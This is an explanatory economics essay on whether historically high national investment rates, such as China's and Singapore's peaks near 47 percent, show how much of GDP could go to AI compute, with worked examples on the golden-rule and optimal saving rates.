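# High national investment rates as evidence on how much an economy could spend on AI compute

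## What an investment rate is and why it is compared with AI spending

A country's investment rate is the share of a year's output that goes into buildings, machines, software and other assets that last beyond the year. Economists usually calculate it by dividing gross capital formation (spending on such assets, plus changes in inventories) by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in the year. Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment?*, which reproduces World Bank data, gives a median of 23.4 percent across 185 countries. China, the Soviet Union and several East Asian economies kept their rates between roughly 30 and 47 percent for long periods. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these cases as evidence on how much an economy could spend on AI computing hardware.

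One of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he forecast that total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of US GDP, and compared this with past spending. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at only 0.4 percent of GDP. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 totalled about 40 percent of GDP, or $11 trillion at US scale. Britain, France and Germany each borrowed more than their annual GDP during the First World War. China had invested more than 40 percent of its GDP each year for two decades, which Aschenbrenner equated to $11 trillion a year at US scale.

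As an annual share of GDP, the Chinese figure is about ten times the railway figure, although the two numbers look similar. The railway total covers a decade, so it averages about 4 percent of GDP a year, and all of it went into one kind of asset. The Chinese figure recurs every year and covers all investment, including housing, roads and factories.

Aschenbrenner drew a modest conclusion from the list. He wrote that spending $1 trillion a year on AI would be among the largest capital buildouts in history but "would not be unprecedented". He did not argue that 40 percent of GDP could go to AI. In a footnote he went further, writing that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability) raised economic growth substantially, "$10T+ annually would start being plausible". His reference class for that figure is the investment rates of countries in high-growth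 periods. He also compared forecasts of world AI investment with US GDP alone, which makes the shares look larger than they would against world output.

The argument deserves a careful look because the essay has held up fairly well. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that by May 2026 most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true, gained support or stayed on track, though most of the political proposals had not.

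### The national accounts and the US baseline

National accountants divide GDP by who buys the output:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Net exports are exports minus imports. When a US company imports an AI server, investment rises and net exports fall by the same amount, so the purchase itself leaves GDP unchanged.

In this equation, "investment" means private investment only. Government purchases include both day-to-day services and capital spending on things like roads, schools and military equipment. To calculate an investment rate for the whole economy, we have to move that capital spending from government purchases to investment. The table shows this adjustment for the United States in 2025, using levels from *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts.

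| Component, 2025 | $ billion | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household consumption | 20,956 | 68.1% |
| Government consumption | 4,165 | 13.5% |
| Private investment | 5,463 | 17.8% |
| Government investment | 1,109 | 3.6% |
| Net exports | −926 | −3.0% |
| GDP | 30,767 | 100% |

Private and government investment together come to $6,572 billion, a US investment rate of 21.4 percent, which is the baseline for the comparisons that follow. This rate is ordinary for the United States. *USA: Capital investment, percent of GDP*, a page from the data aggregator The Global Economy, shows that since 1960 the rate has ranged from 17.8 percent in 2009 to 25.1 percent in 1979.

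The AI boom had not visibly moved the investment rate by the end of 2025. Spending on information-processing equipment, which includes servers, rose by about a third between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Yet private investment slipped from 18.0 percent of GDP in 2024 to 17.7 percent in 2025, according to BEA's *Shares of gross domestic product*. Companies bought more equipment and software, but construction of housing and commercial buildings shrank in real terms, so the mix of investment changed more than the total. This may no longer hold, because BEA listed investment first among the contributors to annualised growth of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

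The accounts also identify where the resources for investment come from. National saving is the part of output that neither households nor the government consume. Rearranging the equation gives:

investment = national saving + foreign borrowing

An economy that invests more than it saves must import the difference, and it pays by borrowing abroad or selling assets to foreigners. Counting only trade, US saving in 2025 was 18.4 percent of GDP, and the trade deficit supplied the other 3.0 points of investment. The full accounts also include income and transfers that cross the border. In those accounts, BEA's *Gross domestic investment* was $6,309 billion in 2024, while its series that adds capital transactions and net lending to investment was $5,129 billion. The rest of the world financed the difference of about $1,180 billion, nearly a fifth of the investment.

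This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever causes investment to change. Unless output rises, an extra trillion dollars of AI hardware has to displace other investment, household consumption or government consumption, or be financed by foreigners. The world as a whole can't use foreign financing because it has no one outside to borrow from.

Adding Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion to US investment in 2025, with output and all other investment unchanged, would have raised the rate from 21.4 to 24.6 percent, still below the 1979 peak, so the claim in his main text hardly depends on the example of China. The $10 trillion in his footnote is about one and a half times total US investment that year, so that claim depends far more on the example of high-investment countries.

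### Gross investment, net investment and the capital stock

Investment is a flow, so much per year. The capital stock is the value of all the buildings, machines and software that exist at one moment. Gross investment adds to the stock, and depreciation (wear and obsolescence) subtracts from it:

next year's capital = this year's capital + gross investment − depreciation

Net investment is gross investment minus depreciation, and only net investment enlarges the capital stock. US depreciation in 2025, measured as the gap between GDP and net domestic product in BEA's tables, was $5,066 billion, or 16.5 percent of GDP. The investment rate was 21.4 percent, so 16.5 points replaced capital that had worn out or become obsolete and 4.9 points enlarged the stock. BEA's *Net domestic investment* gives almost the same result directly, at $1,503 billion.

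International comparisons of investment rates depend on the measure used. Factshot lists gross capital formation at 40.6 percent of GDP for China and 21.8 percent for the United States. The think tank ITIF (2026) counts only what it calls productive capital, which excludes housing, and gets 31 percent for China and 17 percent for the United States in 2024. It adds that the gap between the countries is wider in net terms.

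Flow and stock together also explain why high investment and high growth so often go together. For capital to grow at the same pace as output, an economy needs roughly this investment rate:

investment rate = capital-output ratio × (growth rate + depreciation rate)

The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by annual output. Suppose it is 3 and the stock loses 5.5 percent of its value a year, which matches the US depreciation figure above. To keep capital growing in step with output, the investment rate must then be 3 times the sum of the depreciation and growth rates. With growth of 2.1 percent, the US rate in 2025, that is 3 × 7.6 = 22.8 percent, not far from the actual investment rate. With growth of 8 percent, it is 3 × 13.5 = 40.5 percent. This is relevant to Aschenbrenner's footnote because he made the $10 trillion conditional on faster growth. It also makes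 a high investment rate in a fast-growing country weak evidence about what a slow-growing one would do.

### What extra capital produces

Whether a high rate is worth sustaining depends on what the additional capital yields. Economists start from a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. The White House, in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the usual three: the quantity of labour, the quantity of capital, and total factor productivity, which stands for how much output an economy gets from given amounts of the other two. A common version is the Cobb–Douglas function:

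Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. The exponent α is capital's share of income if markets are competitive. A conventional value for α is one third.

The marginal product of capital is the extra annual output from one more unit of capital, with labour and productivity unchanged. In this function it equals α × Y/K. With α at one third and a capital-output ratio of 3, another dollar of capital yields about 11 cents of output a year. If the capital stock doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by only 26 percent, and the yield on another dollar of capital falls to 7 cents. If each dollar of capital loses 5.5 cents a year to depreciation, the net return falls from about 5.6 cents to 1.5 cents.

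These are diminishing returns. How quickly they set in depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which is a large part of the dispute about AI. If AI systems can do more and more of the work people now do, adding capital leads to a shortage of workers more slowly, and the return on it may hold up at investment rates that would have been wasteful before.

To work out how much of a country's past growth came from investment, economists use growth accounting:

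output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + productivity growth

If an economy has a capital share of one third, and in one year its capital grows 9 percent and its labour force 1.5 percent, capital contributes 3 percentage points to output growth and labour contributes 1. If output grows 6 percent that year, the remaining 2 points are counted as productivity growth. Nobody measures productivity growth directly. It is calculated as this remainder, so it also includes errors in measuring capital or output.

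In this example capital grows faster than output, so the economy must invest a rising share of its output to keep capital growing at 9 percent. This is why growth that comes mainly from accumulating capital is hard to sustain. Growth accounting does not establish what caused the growth, however. Better technology raises the return on capital and so attracts investment, but growth accounting attributes the growth from that investment to capital.

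### AI compute investment

AI compute investment means annual spending on AI chips, servers, networking, data centres and the power supply built for them. It is currently a small part of gross investment, at a few percent of GDP. Published estimates differ in what they include. Epoch AI, a research group, approximates US data-centre investment by adding up computer spending above its earlier trend, data-centre construction, and its own estimate for networking equipment. These categories do not include power plants. The Bank for International Settlements describes its measure more loosely, as data centres and related technological infrastructure.

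The cost of training a single model is a different and much smaller quantity. People often say that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, cost $100 million to train. Aschenbrenner pointed out that this is roughly the cost of renting the chips for the run, and estimated that building the cluster cost about $500 million. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* reports a larger multiple from Cottier and colleagues (2024), who put the cost of computing infrastructure at ten times the cost of training a model. It also notes that the same infrastructure can train several models. Adding the rental cost of each run to the cost of the cluster would count the same chips twice.

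A national investment rate should be compared only with total annual AI investment, not with the cost of the largest cluster. Aschenbrenner projected that around 2030 a single training cluster would cost over $1 trillion, while worldwide AI investment that year would be about $8 trillion. The total is much larger because several companies would be building clusters, and most chips would probably run models for users instead of training them.

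### An observed maximum and a limit

Some economists calculate how much AI investment would be worthwhile instead of relying on historical precedent. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, calculates investment rather than taking it as given, and includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of building up capital quickly. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) defines an AI investment rate, AI investment divided by final output, and calculates its optimal path. The optimal rate declines over time if AI only speeds up research, because new ideas become harder to find, and generally rises if AI only automates tasks, because the gains from automation arrive gradually. If AI does both, the rate first falls and later rises. Such results depend on assumptions about technology that can't be derived from any country's past investment rate.

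The highest investment rate a country has reached is an observed maximum. It shows that such a rate was possible there, with that population, growth rate and mix of assets. A limit is a rate that an economy could not exceed, or would be worse off exceeding, for a reason that one can name and check. The US maximum since 1960 is 25.1 percent, but this does not show that the country could not invest 26 percent. China's rate of over 40 percent shows that a large economy can invest that much, but it is not a limit either. Some economies might be able to invest 50 percent, while 30 percent might be too much for a country whose households will not save.

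## How high national investment rates have gone

Singapore invested 46.9 percent of its GDP in 1984, and China invested 46.6 percent in 2011. These are the highest peaks among the economies that usually come up in this debate. Singapore's rate fell below 40 percent in 1986, while China's stayed above 40 percent for about two decades.

A country's measured investment rate depends on the prices used to value investment and GDP. National accounts use the prices that people in the country paid that year. The Penn World Table, a database for comparing economies, uses a common set of international prices, known as purchasing power parity (PPP) prices. The two methods can give rates that differ by ten percentage points or more for the same country and year, so the last column of the table shows which prices the historical figures are based on.

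The figures for China, and most of the latest figures, come from CEIC's *China Investment*. IndexMundi's *Singapore* reproduces the World Bank's yearly series for that country. *China's Investment Rate* (Holz, 2015) describes the peaks of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the Penn World Table. The early rates for South Korea and Malaysia come from the same database, through FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities* and the matching series for Malaysia. The first Soviet row comes from *Soviet Economic Growth* (Ofer), and the second Soviet row and Japan's early rate come from *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001). The entries for Thailand, and for Malaysia's peak and durations, are rough orders of magnitude.

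| Economy | Early rate | Peak | Years above 35% | Years above 40% | Latest | Prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 15.4% (1962) | 46.6% (2011) | over 20 | about 20 | 40.6% (2024) | National |
| Singapore | 11.3% (1960) | 46.9% (1984) | 24 | 10 | 22.5% (2025) | National |
| Malaysia | 9.8% (1955) | low 40s (mid-1990s) | about 10 | about 4 | 19.7% (2025) | PPP for 1955, then national |
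| Thailand | mid-teens (1960) | low 40s (early 1990s) | under 10 | about 5 | low 20s | National |
| Japan | 17% (1950) | about 40% (1973) | about 20, at or near 35% | 1 at most | 27.6% (2025) | PPP |
| South Korea | 16.6% (1953) | about 40% (late 1970s to mid-1990s) | several, with breaks | few, if any | 29.6% (2025) | PPP |
| Taiwan | – | just over 30% (1970s) | 0 | 0 | about 25% (2000) | PPP |
| Soviet Union | 27–29% (1960, without inventories) | 29–32% (with inventories) | 0 | 0 | – | National |
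| Soviet Union | 22% (1950) | 35–36% (1980s) | a few | 0 | 35% (1989) | PPP |

China is the only economy in the table that still invests more than 35 percent of GDP. Its early figure is a record low from the aftermath of the Great Leap Forward, so the table overstates how far the rate has risen since. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates 38.8 percent for 2025, which would end a long run of rates above 40 percent. Holz suspects that several percentage points of China's recorded investment rate are really consumption, so the peak may be overstated too.

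The figures for Japan and South Korea are less exact than they look. Allen shows Japan's investment rate reaching 38 percent in 1989 after a long climb, while Holz shows it declining gradually from 1973, though both used editions of the Penn World Table. As a check on the South Korean figure, IndexMundi's *Korea* puts private fixed investment alone at 33 percent of GDP in 1991 at national prices, excluding government and inventory investment. Taiwan's peak may also have been higher at national prices.

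China's lead over its neighbours also came from public investment and housing. The Lowy Institute's *China's high investment rate* splits real investment into business, public and housing. Business investment was 15 percent of GDP both in China in 2015–19 and in South Korea in 1976–80. But China put another 17 percent into public investment and 13 percent into housing, compared with 6 and 7 percent in South Korea. Total investment was therefore 45 percent of GDP in China and 28 percent in South Korea. Taiwan's total in 1971–75 was 26 percent.

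### The Soviet Union and the choice of prices

Ofer estimates that Soviet fixed investment held steady at 27 to 29 percent of gross national product (GNP, which is GDP plus net income from abroad) from about 1960. Allen instead reports that the investment rate rose from 22 percent in 1950 to 35 percent in 1989, shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed.

Part of the gap arises because Ofer's figure excludes inventories, which add 2 to 3 percentage points and bring the total to between 29 and 32 percent. Most of the rest comes from the prices used. Ofer also gives a series at constant 1970 prices, in which fixed investment rises from 14 percent of GNP in 1950 to 33 percent in 1980. Popov (2006), in *Life cycle of the centrally planned economy*, reports a similar rise, from 15 percent in 1950 to over 30 percent in 1985.

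A two-good example shows how investment's share of output can stay flat at current prices while rising at constant prices. Suppose an economy produces only machines, which count as investment, and bread, which counts as consumption. A loaf always costs 1 ruble. In the early year, a machine costs 2 rubles, and the economy makes 20 machines and 100 loaves. In the late year, a machine costs 1 ruble, and the economy makes 80 machines and 200 loaves.

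At each year's own prices, investment is 40 rubles out of 140 in the early year and 80 out of 280 in the late year, which is 29 percent both times. At the late year's prices, the early share drops to 20 out of 120, or 17 percent, so investment seems to have risen from 17 to 29 percent. At the early year's prices, the late share becomes 160 out of 360, or 44 percent, so investment seems to have risen from 29 to 44 percent. All of these figures are correct. The economy spends the same share of its income on machines in both years, but it gets twice as many machines per loaf in the late year because machines have become cheaper.

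Ofer infers that Soviet investment goods became cheaper relative to everything else, because the investment share kept rising after 1960 at constant prices but not at current prices. However, his constant-price series also removes sales taxes and adds back subsidies, so price changes over time are not the only difference between the two series.

Using international prices can change the measured investment rate, just as changing the base year can. If a machine costs as much as two loaves on the world market, machines make up 44 percent of the total in the example's late year, although they took only 29 percent of spending at domestic prices. Allen took the Soviet rates for 1960 to 1989 from the Penn World Table and extended them backwards with an older series. His higher figure for the 1980s is to be expected if Soviet machinery and construction were cheap relative to consumer goods by world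 standards.

Some British economists argued that official Soviet figures for real investment contained unrecorded price increases. If they were right, real investment grew more slowly than the constant-price series shows, and its share rose less steeply. Ofer considered the dispute unsettled. In reply to a similar objection, Allen said that correcting for one estimate of the unrecorded inflation made no meaningful difference to his results.

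Investment as a share of output at current prices is the natural measure of how much of its output a country set aside, which is the question about AI spending. Constant or international prices are better for measuring how much capital the country obtained. At current prices, the Soviet Union invested about 30 percent of its output, below the 35 to 45 percent group, though planners set those prices and they were a poor guide to scarcity. At international prices, it reached only the bottom edge of that group, and only in its last decade.

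The Soviet investment rate of 30 percent was still high. Ofer compares it with the roughly 20 percent that the economist Simon Kuznets considered normal for an advanced economy, and finds that only Japan and Norway in his comparison group invested as much for as long. The Soviet government also spent 15 to 17 percent of GNP on defence in the early 1980s, so the investment rate understates how much output it diverted from consumption.

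### Who has held 40 percent for a decade

China is the only economy in the table whose investment rate at national prices has stayed above 40 percent for ten years in a row. Singapore's rate exceeded 40 percent for ten years in total, but its longest run was seven years, from 1979 to 1985.

At international prices, Singapore's investment rate in the latest edition of the Penn World Table is far from the rate in its national accounts. FRED's series from that edition starts at 46 percent in 1960, is above 40 percent in every year from 1967 to 1997, and reaches 68 percent in 1982. *A Tale of Two Cities* (Young 1992) used an earlier edition, at constant international prices, and found 9 percent for 1960 and 43 percent for 1984, which is close to the national accounts. A count of high-investment economies is therefore safer at national prices, which do not change when statisticians revise their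 international price comparisons.

Few economies invest at this rate at any one time. In the World Bank data that Factshot reproduces, China's 40.6 percent ranks eighth among the latest figures for 185 economies. Some of those figures are old, and the highest, Micronesia's, dates from 1983. In a shorter Factshot ranking that leaves out Micronesia, only Iran, Mauritania and Algeria are above China. A full count of economies that have kept investment at 40 percent for a decade would probably add only a handful to China and Singapore. Those likely include Algeria, which exports oil and gas, and Bhutan, which has under a million people and has built large hydropower dams.

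Of these economies, China and Singapore were catching up with richer countries, Algeria and Iran have oil and gas revenue, and Mauritania exports iron ore. In very small economies such as Bhutan and Micronesia, a few large projects can push the rate up by many percentage points. None of these economies was among the world's richest when its rate passed 40 percent, so there is no close precedent for the United States today.

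### Net investment in China and the United States

ITIF took its investment figures for China and the United States from McKinsey's *Catalyzing Competitiveness* (2026), which covers investment in infrastructure, non-residential buildings, machinery, software, and research and development (R&D). On this measure, China's gross investment rate is almost twice the US rate. After subtracting depreciation, McKinsey puts China's net rate at 23 percent of GDP, nearly six times the US rate of about 4 percent.

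ITIF's headline figure, that China's net investment is eight times America's, also depends on a price adjustment. At market exchange rates, China added about $4.4 trillion to its productive capital in 2024 and the United States added about $1 trillion. McKinsey converts the Chinese figure to $8.8 trillion with a general purchasing power parity (PPP) index, because a dollar buys more cement and more researchers in China. This adjustment is probably too large for equipment that trades on world markets, such as advanced chips.

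McKinsey's figures imply that depreciation equals about 8 percent of GDP in China and 13 percent in the United States. McKinsey attributes the difference to China's newer infrastructure and factories. Productive capital in most advanced economies is worth roughly one year's GDP, so the American stock loses about 12 percent of its value a year. China's stock is 1.7 times as large relative to its economy, which implies a loss of 4 to 5 percent a year. The mix of assets probably matters as well, because software and R&D make up more of American investment and become obsolete much faster than railways and buildings.

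China's net rate is far less certain than its gross rate. The economist John Ross, in an article on leaf.dance, gives net fixed investment of 16 percent of GDP for China and 5 percent for the United States. His Chinese figure is 7 points below McKinsey's 23 percent, although it should be higher because his measure includes housing. With gross fixed investment at about 40 percent, Ross's figure implies that depreciation equals 24 percent of Chinese GDP, three times McKinsey's figure for a narrower set of assets. The American estimates are close to each other and to BEA's 4.9 percent. China's net rate is thus between three and six times the American one, and most of that range comes from disagreement about how fast Chinese capital wears out.

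### Have investment shares been rising for two centuries?

Ross mainly aims to defend China's high investment rate. He argues that the share of output going to investment has risen ever since the Industrial Revolution, as Karl Marx predicted, and that China is the latest stage. For each period he takes the major economy that was growing fastest. Britain invested about 3 percent of GDP just before industrialisation and 10 percent by the 1830s. Each later leader invested a larger share of GDP and grew faster than the one before. He thinks Western countries now grow slowly because they invest too little.

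We can test this by estimating how much investment each leader's growth would have required anyway. The last column below applies the earlier formula for keeping capital growing at the same rate as output, with the same modern US values for the capital-output ratio and depreciation.

| Leading economy | Fixed investment, share of GDP | Annual growth over its best 46 years | Rate needed to sustain that growth |
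| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 10% | 2.0% | 22.5% |
| United States | just over 20% | 4.8% | 30.9% |
| West Germany | 30% | 5.3% | 32.4% |
| Japan | over 35% | 6.4% | 35.7% |
| South Korea | over 35% | 8.4% | 41.7% |
| China | just over 40% | 8.9% | 43.2% |

From West Germany onwards, actual investment is close to what growth alone would require. Countries that grew faster needed to invest more, so the post-war steps in Ross's sequence can be explained without a separate tendency for the investment share to rise. The formula can't show whether investment caused growth or growth attracted investment, so it doesn't refute Ross on that point.

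The two earlier cases, Britain and the United States, support Ross better. Both countries invested much less than the formula requires, which means they needed less capital per unit of output than a modern economy, or their capital wore out more slowly. Industrialisation raised the investment share from about 3 percent to 20 percent. But by Ross's own account, the American share then stayed slightly above 20 percent for about 140 years, apart from a collapse in the Great Depression.

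Much of Ross's result also follows from how he chooses his leaders. If fast growth requires high investment, the fastest-growing economies will always be high investors. If he had chosen the richest large economy of each period instead, investment rates would rise from Britain to the United States, where the sequence would end. Ross also omits the Soviet Union, whose investment share at constant prices more than doubled between 1950 and 1980, while its growth fell from 5.7 percent a year in the 1950s to 2.6 percent in the late 1970s.

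High investment rates have not lasted within individual countries. Holz finds that the ratio of investment to GDP "invariably" peaks and then falls, although the turn can take decades. At international prices, Germany's rate fell from just under 40 percent in 1960 to about 20 percent fifty years later. Japan's halved between 1973 and 2011. Even the US rate has fallen in net terms. McKinsey's *Secular stagnation and low investment* puts US net fixed investment at 12 percent of GDP in 1950, 8 percent in 2007 and 4 percent in 2014. Nearly every rich country's rate has fallen at a similar stage of development, so the decline looks more like a regular feature of growing rich than a mistake that slowed growth, as Ross could argue it was.

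Holz agrees with Ross that China's rate is not an anomaly, but for a different reason. In 2011 a Chinese worker had about a fifth as much capital as an American one, and Holz expected China to keep investing heavily for another two or three decades while it closed the gap. McKinsey estimates that productive capital per worker is still only roughly $80,000 in China, compared with $340,000 in the United States. This gap is a good reason for China to invest a larger share of its output than the United States does, but the reason weakens as China catches up. The United States has no richer economy of its own size to catch up with, so it would need a different reason to raise its investment rate to Chinese levels, such as a new technology that makes far more capital worth having.

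## What could limit the share of output invested

Investment peaked at about 47 percent of GDP in China and Singapore, but these peaks don't establish the highest possible share. Four obstacles could limit it, each at a different level.

The physical ceiling is the most an economy could invest regardless of what people want. It equals output minus what people need to survive, or the quantity of machines and buildings the economy can make or import, whichever is less. The consumption-maximising rate is the constant investment rate that gives the highest long-run consumption per person. The socially optimal rate also takes into account the consumption people give up before reaching that long run, so it depends on how much weight a society puts on its future. The politically tolerable rate is the highest that households will accept or a government can impose.

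A country can exceed the consumption-maximising and socially optimal investment rates for decades, though it will be worse off for it. An investment rate of 45 percent of output therefore shows that a country's physical and political ceilings were at least that high, but not that investing so much was a good idea.

### The physical ceiling and Fel'dman's model

Subsistence limits investment mainly in poor countries. If a country produces $1,000 per person and people need $800 to stay alive and able to work, it can invest at most 20 percent of its output. The United States produces about $90,000 per person, so it could meet subsistence needs and still invest a far larger share than any country ever has. A rich country is limited more by the capacity of its construction firms and machine makers. In the United States, these firms and foreign suppliers delivered capital goods worth 21.4 percent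 of GDP in 2025. They could not have doubled this within a year, no matter how much households cut their consumption.

Grigory Fel'dman, an economist at the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, worked out the consequences of this constraint in *National Income and Its Growth* (1928). He divided a closed economy into two sectors. One makes the consumer goods needed to keep consumption at its present level, and the other makes everything needed for expansion. Equipment can't move between them, because nobody can build a steel rolling mill with a loom, for example. The economy therefore can't invest more in any year than its capital-goods sector produces.

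If both sectors grow at the same pace, Fel'dman's result is:

growth rate = output per unit of capital in the capital-goods sector × that sector's share of all capital

In one of his examples, a unit of capital in either sector yields 0.485 units of output a year. If the capital-goods sector holds one sixth of all capital, the economy invests 17 percent of net output and grows 8.1 percent a year. To grow 16.2 percent a year, the economy needs one third of its capital in that sector and must invest 33 percent of net output. Growth can never exceed 48.5 percent a year, the rate if the capital-goods sector held all the capital.

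Planners can raise this ceiling over time by using new machines to make more machines. The lecture note *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019) expresses the choice as the share of new capital goods that planners put back into the capital-goods sector. Suppose a unit of capital yields 0.25 units of output a year in that sector, as in the note's example, and nothing depreciates. If planners put back 70 percent of new capital goods instead of 20 percent, consumption is lower for 14 years and higher from the fifteenth. If they put back 80 percent, consumption stays lower for two more years.

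This was an argument for building heavy industry first, on the grounds that consumers would eventually gain. It attracted new interest when countries such as India took up development planning. Hagemann (2022), in *Feldman and the Strategy for Economic Growth*, cites a model by the Indian planner P. C. Mahalanobis as an example.

The model omits the shortages of food, foreign exchange and skilled labour that, according to the reference entry *Feldman, Grigory Alexandrovich*, would probably arise as growth accelerated. Fel'dman openly assumed that any quantity and kind of labour was available. The model also leaves out trade, which lets a country exchange exports for machines and so makes the size of its own machine industry matter less. Finally, the model's return on capital does not fall as capital accumulates. In the lecture note's example, where a unit of capital in the consumer sector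 yields 0.33 units of output, the 70 percent plan would eventually devote 64 percent of output to investment without slowing growth.

Western economists of the 1940s had a similar theory, the Harrod–Domar model. Robert Solow later recalled that it implied a country with surplus labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. He thought this was unsound. In the model he published in 1956, returns to capital diminish, so an economy can invest too much.

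### The rate that maximises long-run consumption

In Solow's model an economy invests a constant share s of its output every year. The production function is the Cobb–Douglas function from the first section, except that productivity A now multiplies labour:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Labour grows at rate n, productivity grows at rate g, and capital depreciates at rate δ. In the long run capital and output both grow at n + g, and the capital-output ratio settles at:

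K/Y = s / (n + g + δ)

Putting this ratio into the production function gives output per unit of effective labour, meaning labour multiplied by productivity. Households consume the fraction 1 − s of it:

C/(A × L) = (1 − s) × [s / (n + g + δ)]^(α/(1−α))

Long-run consumption is highest when the investment rate, s, equals capital's share of income, α. A higher investment rate raises output but leaves a smaller fraction of it for consumption. Consumption peaks where a small increase in s lowers that fraction by the same percentage as it raises output, which means 1/(1 − s) = α/[(1 − α) × s], and therefore s = α.

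Edmund Phelps published this result in 1961 as the golden rule of capital accumulation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006) explains that the name refers to the ethic of treating others as oneself, because every generation saves the same share. Equivalently, the return on capital, after depreciation, equals the growth rate of the economy. In *Golden Rule* (2018), Phelps gives another version, in which the nation's consumption equals its wages and its saving equals its profits.

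If capital's share is one third, the exponent α/(1 − α) is one half, and long-run consumption is proportional to (1 − s) × √s, where s is the investment rate. This equals 0.358 at an investment rate of 20 percent, 0.385 at 33 percent, where it peaks, and 0.369 at 45 percent. The peak is quite flat. An economy that invests 45 percent forever consumes only 4 percent less than the maximum, and one that invests 20 percent consumes 7 percent less.

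A higher capital share moves the peak up. The table shows long-run consumption as a percentage of the best attainable with each capital share.

| Investment rate | Capital share 1/3 | Capital share 0.4 | Capital share 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 93 | 84 | 64 |
| 33% | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| 40% | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| 45% | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| 50% | 92 | 97 | 100 |

If AI raised capital's share of income, as some economists expect, the investment rate that maximises long-run consumption would rise with it. With a capital share of one half, an economy that invests 20 percent of output forgoes more than a third of the long-run consumption it could have.

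The golden-rule rate doesn't depend on growth or depreciation. A fast-growing economy needs more investment to maintain a given capital-output ratio, but its best ratio is correspondingly lower.

Long-run comparisons leave out how consumption changes during the transition to a new investment rate. Suppose capital's share of income is one third, labour grows 1 percent a year, productivity grows 2 percent and capital depreciates 5 percent. If an economy raises its investment rate from 20 to 33 percent, consumption immediately falls by 17 percent. Consumption takes about 20 years to return to the path it would have followed at the old rate, and eventually settles about 8 percent above it. If an economy lowers its rate from 45 to 33 percent, consumption immediately rises by 21 percent. The gain over the old path then shrinks, but always remains at least 4 percent.

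The case for moving to the golden-rule saving rate is therefore much stronger for an economy that saves more than that rate than for one that saves less. Phelps showed in 1965, with help from Tjalling Koopmans on the proof, that an economy that permanently saves more than the golden-rule rate could let some generations consume more without any other generation consuming less. Economists call this dynamic inefficiency. In an economy that saves less than the golden-rule rate, people alive now would have to consume less so that their descendants could consume more. Phelps therefore regards the rule mainly as a warning against saving too much.

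### What a society that discounts the future would choose

To decide whether the living should make that sacrifice, a society has to weigh consumption today against consumption later. The mathematician Frank Ramsey first analysed this problem rigorously in 1928. In the modern version, a society keeps investing until the return on capital, after depreciation, falls to:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here ρ is the rate at which the society discounts future well-being simply because it comes later, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. If θ is 2, a 1 percent rise in consumption reduces the value of another dollar by about 2 percent. Faster productivity growth makes future people richer, so investment for their benefit must earn a higher return.

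The gross return on capital is α × Y/K, so the best capital-output ratio is α/(r + δ). Multiplying this by n + g + δ gives the investment rate that maintains it:

s = α × (n + g + δ) / (r + δ)

This is the modified golden rule. In the same economy as before, with ρ at 2 percent and θ at 2, r is 6 percent and the optimal investment rate is one third of 8/11, or about 24 percent. That is nine points below the golden-rule rate and not far above the 21.4 percent that the United States invested in 2025.

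The optimal investment rate depends on the assumptions. A society that did not discount future well-being, with ρ at zero, would invest 30 percent of output. One with a capital share of one half and the original preferences would invest 36 percent. If productivity grew 7 percent a year instead of 2, the optimal rate would fall to 21 percent, because people who expect their grandchildren to be several times richer have less reason to save for them. With these preferences, permanently fast growth does not justify investing 40 percent.

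Households left to themselves may also save less than they would collectively like. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes work by Phelps and Robert Pollak on families in which parents care about their children and grandchildren equally, but each generation cares most about itself. Parents therefore want their children to save more for the grandchildren than the children will choose to. A policy that makes every generation save more can then benefit all of them. This is a reasonable argument for a government to raise investment above the level the market would produce, but it doesn't support going beyond the golden rule.

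No comparable formula exists for the politically tolerable rate. In the example above, moving from 20 to 33 percent immediately cuts consumption by a sixth, and many older people would not live to benefit. In a democracy, the highest tolerable rate could well be lower than the socially optimal rate. A government that does not need households' consent can exceed both the optimal and the golden-rule rate. Even Fel'dman, writing for Soviet planners, noted that a temporary cut in wages to pay for new equipment would be hard to bring about.

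### Testing whether countries have invested too much

We can test whether an economy is past the golden rule by comparing its return on capital with its growth rate, but the result depends on which return we use. When *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (Abel, Mankiw and colleagues, 1989) examined the question, profit rates in the United States suggested a return of about 10 percent, far above growth, which would mean that the country had too little capital. Treasury bills had returned only 0.3 percent a year after inflation between 1926 and 1986, far below growth, which would mean that it had too much.

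They proposed instead comparing the income that capital earns with the amount that the economy invests. If capital income exceeds investment by a clear margin every year, the capital stock on balance adds to consumption, and the economy is dynamically efficient. If investment exceeds capital income every year, the capital stock on balance takes away from consumption, and the economy is inefficient. If the sign of the difference changes from year to year, the test is inconclusive.

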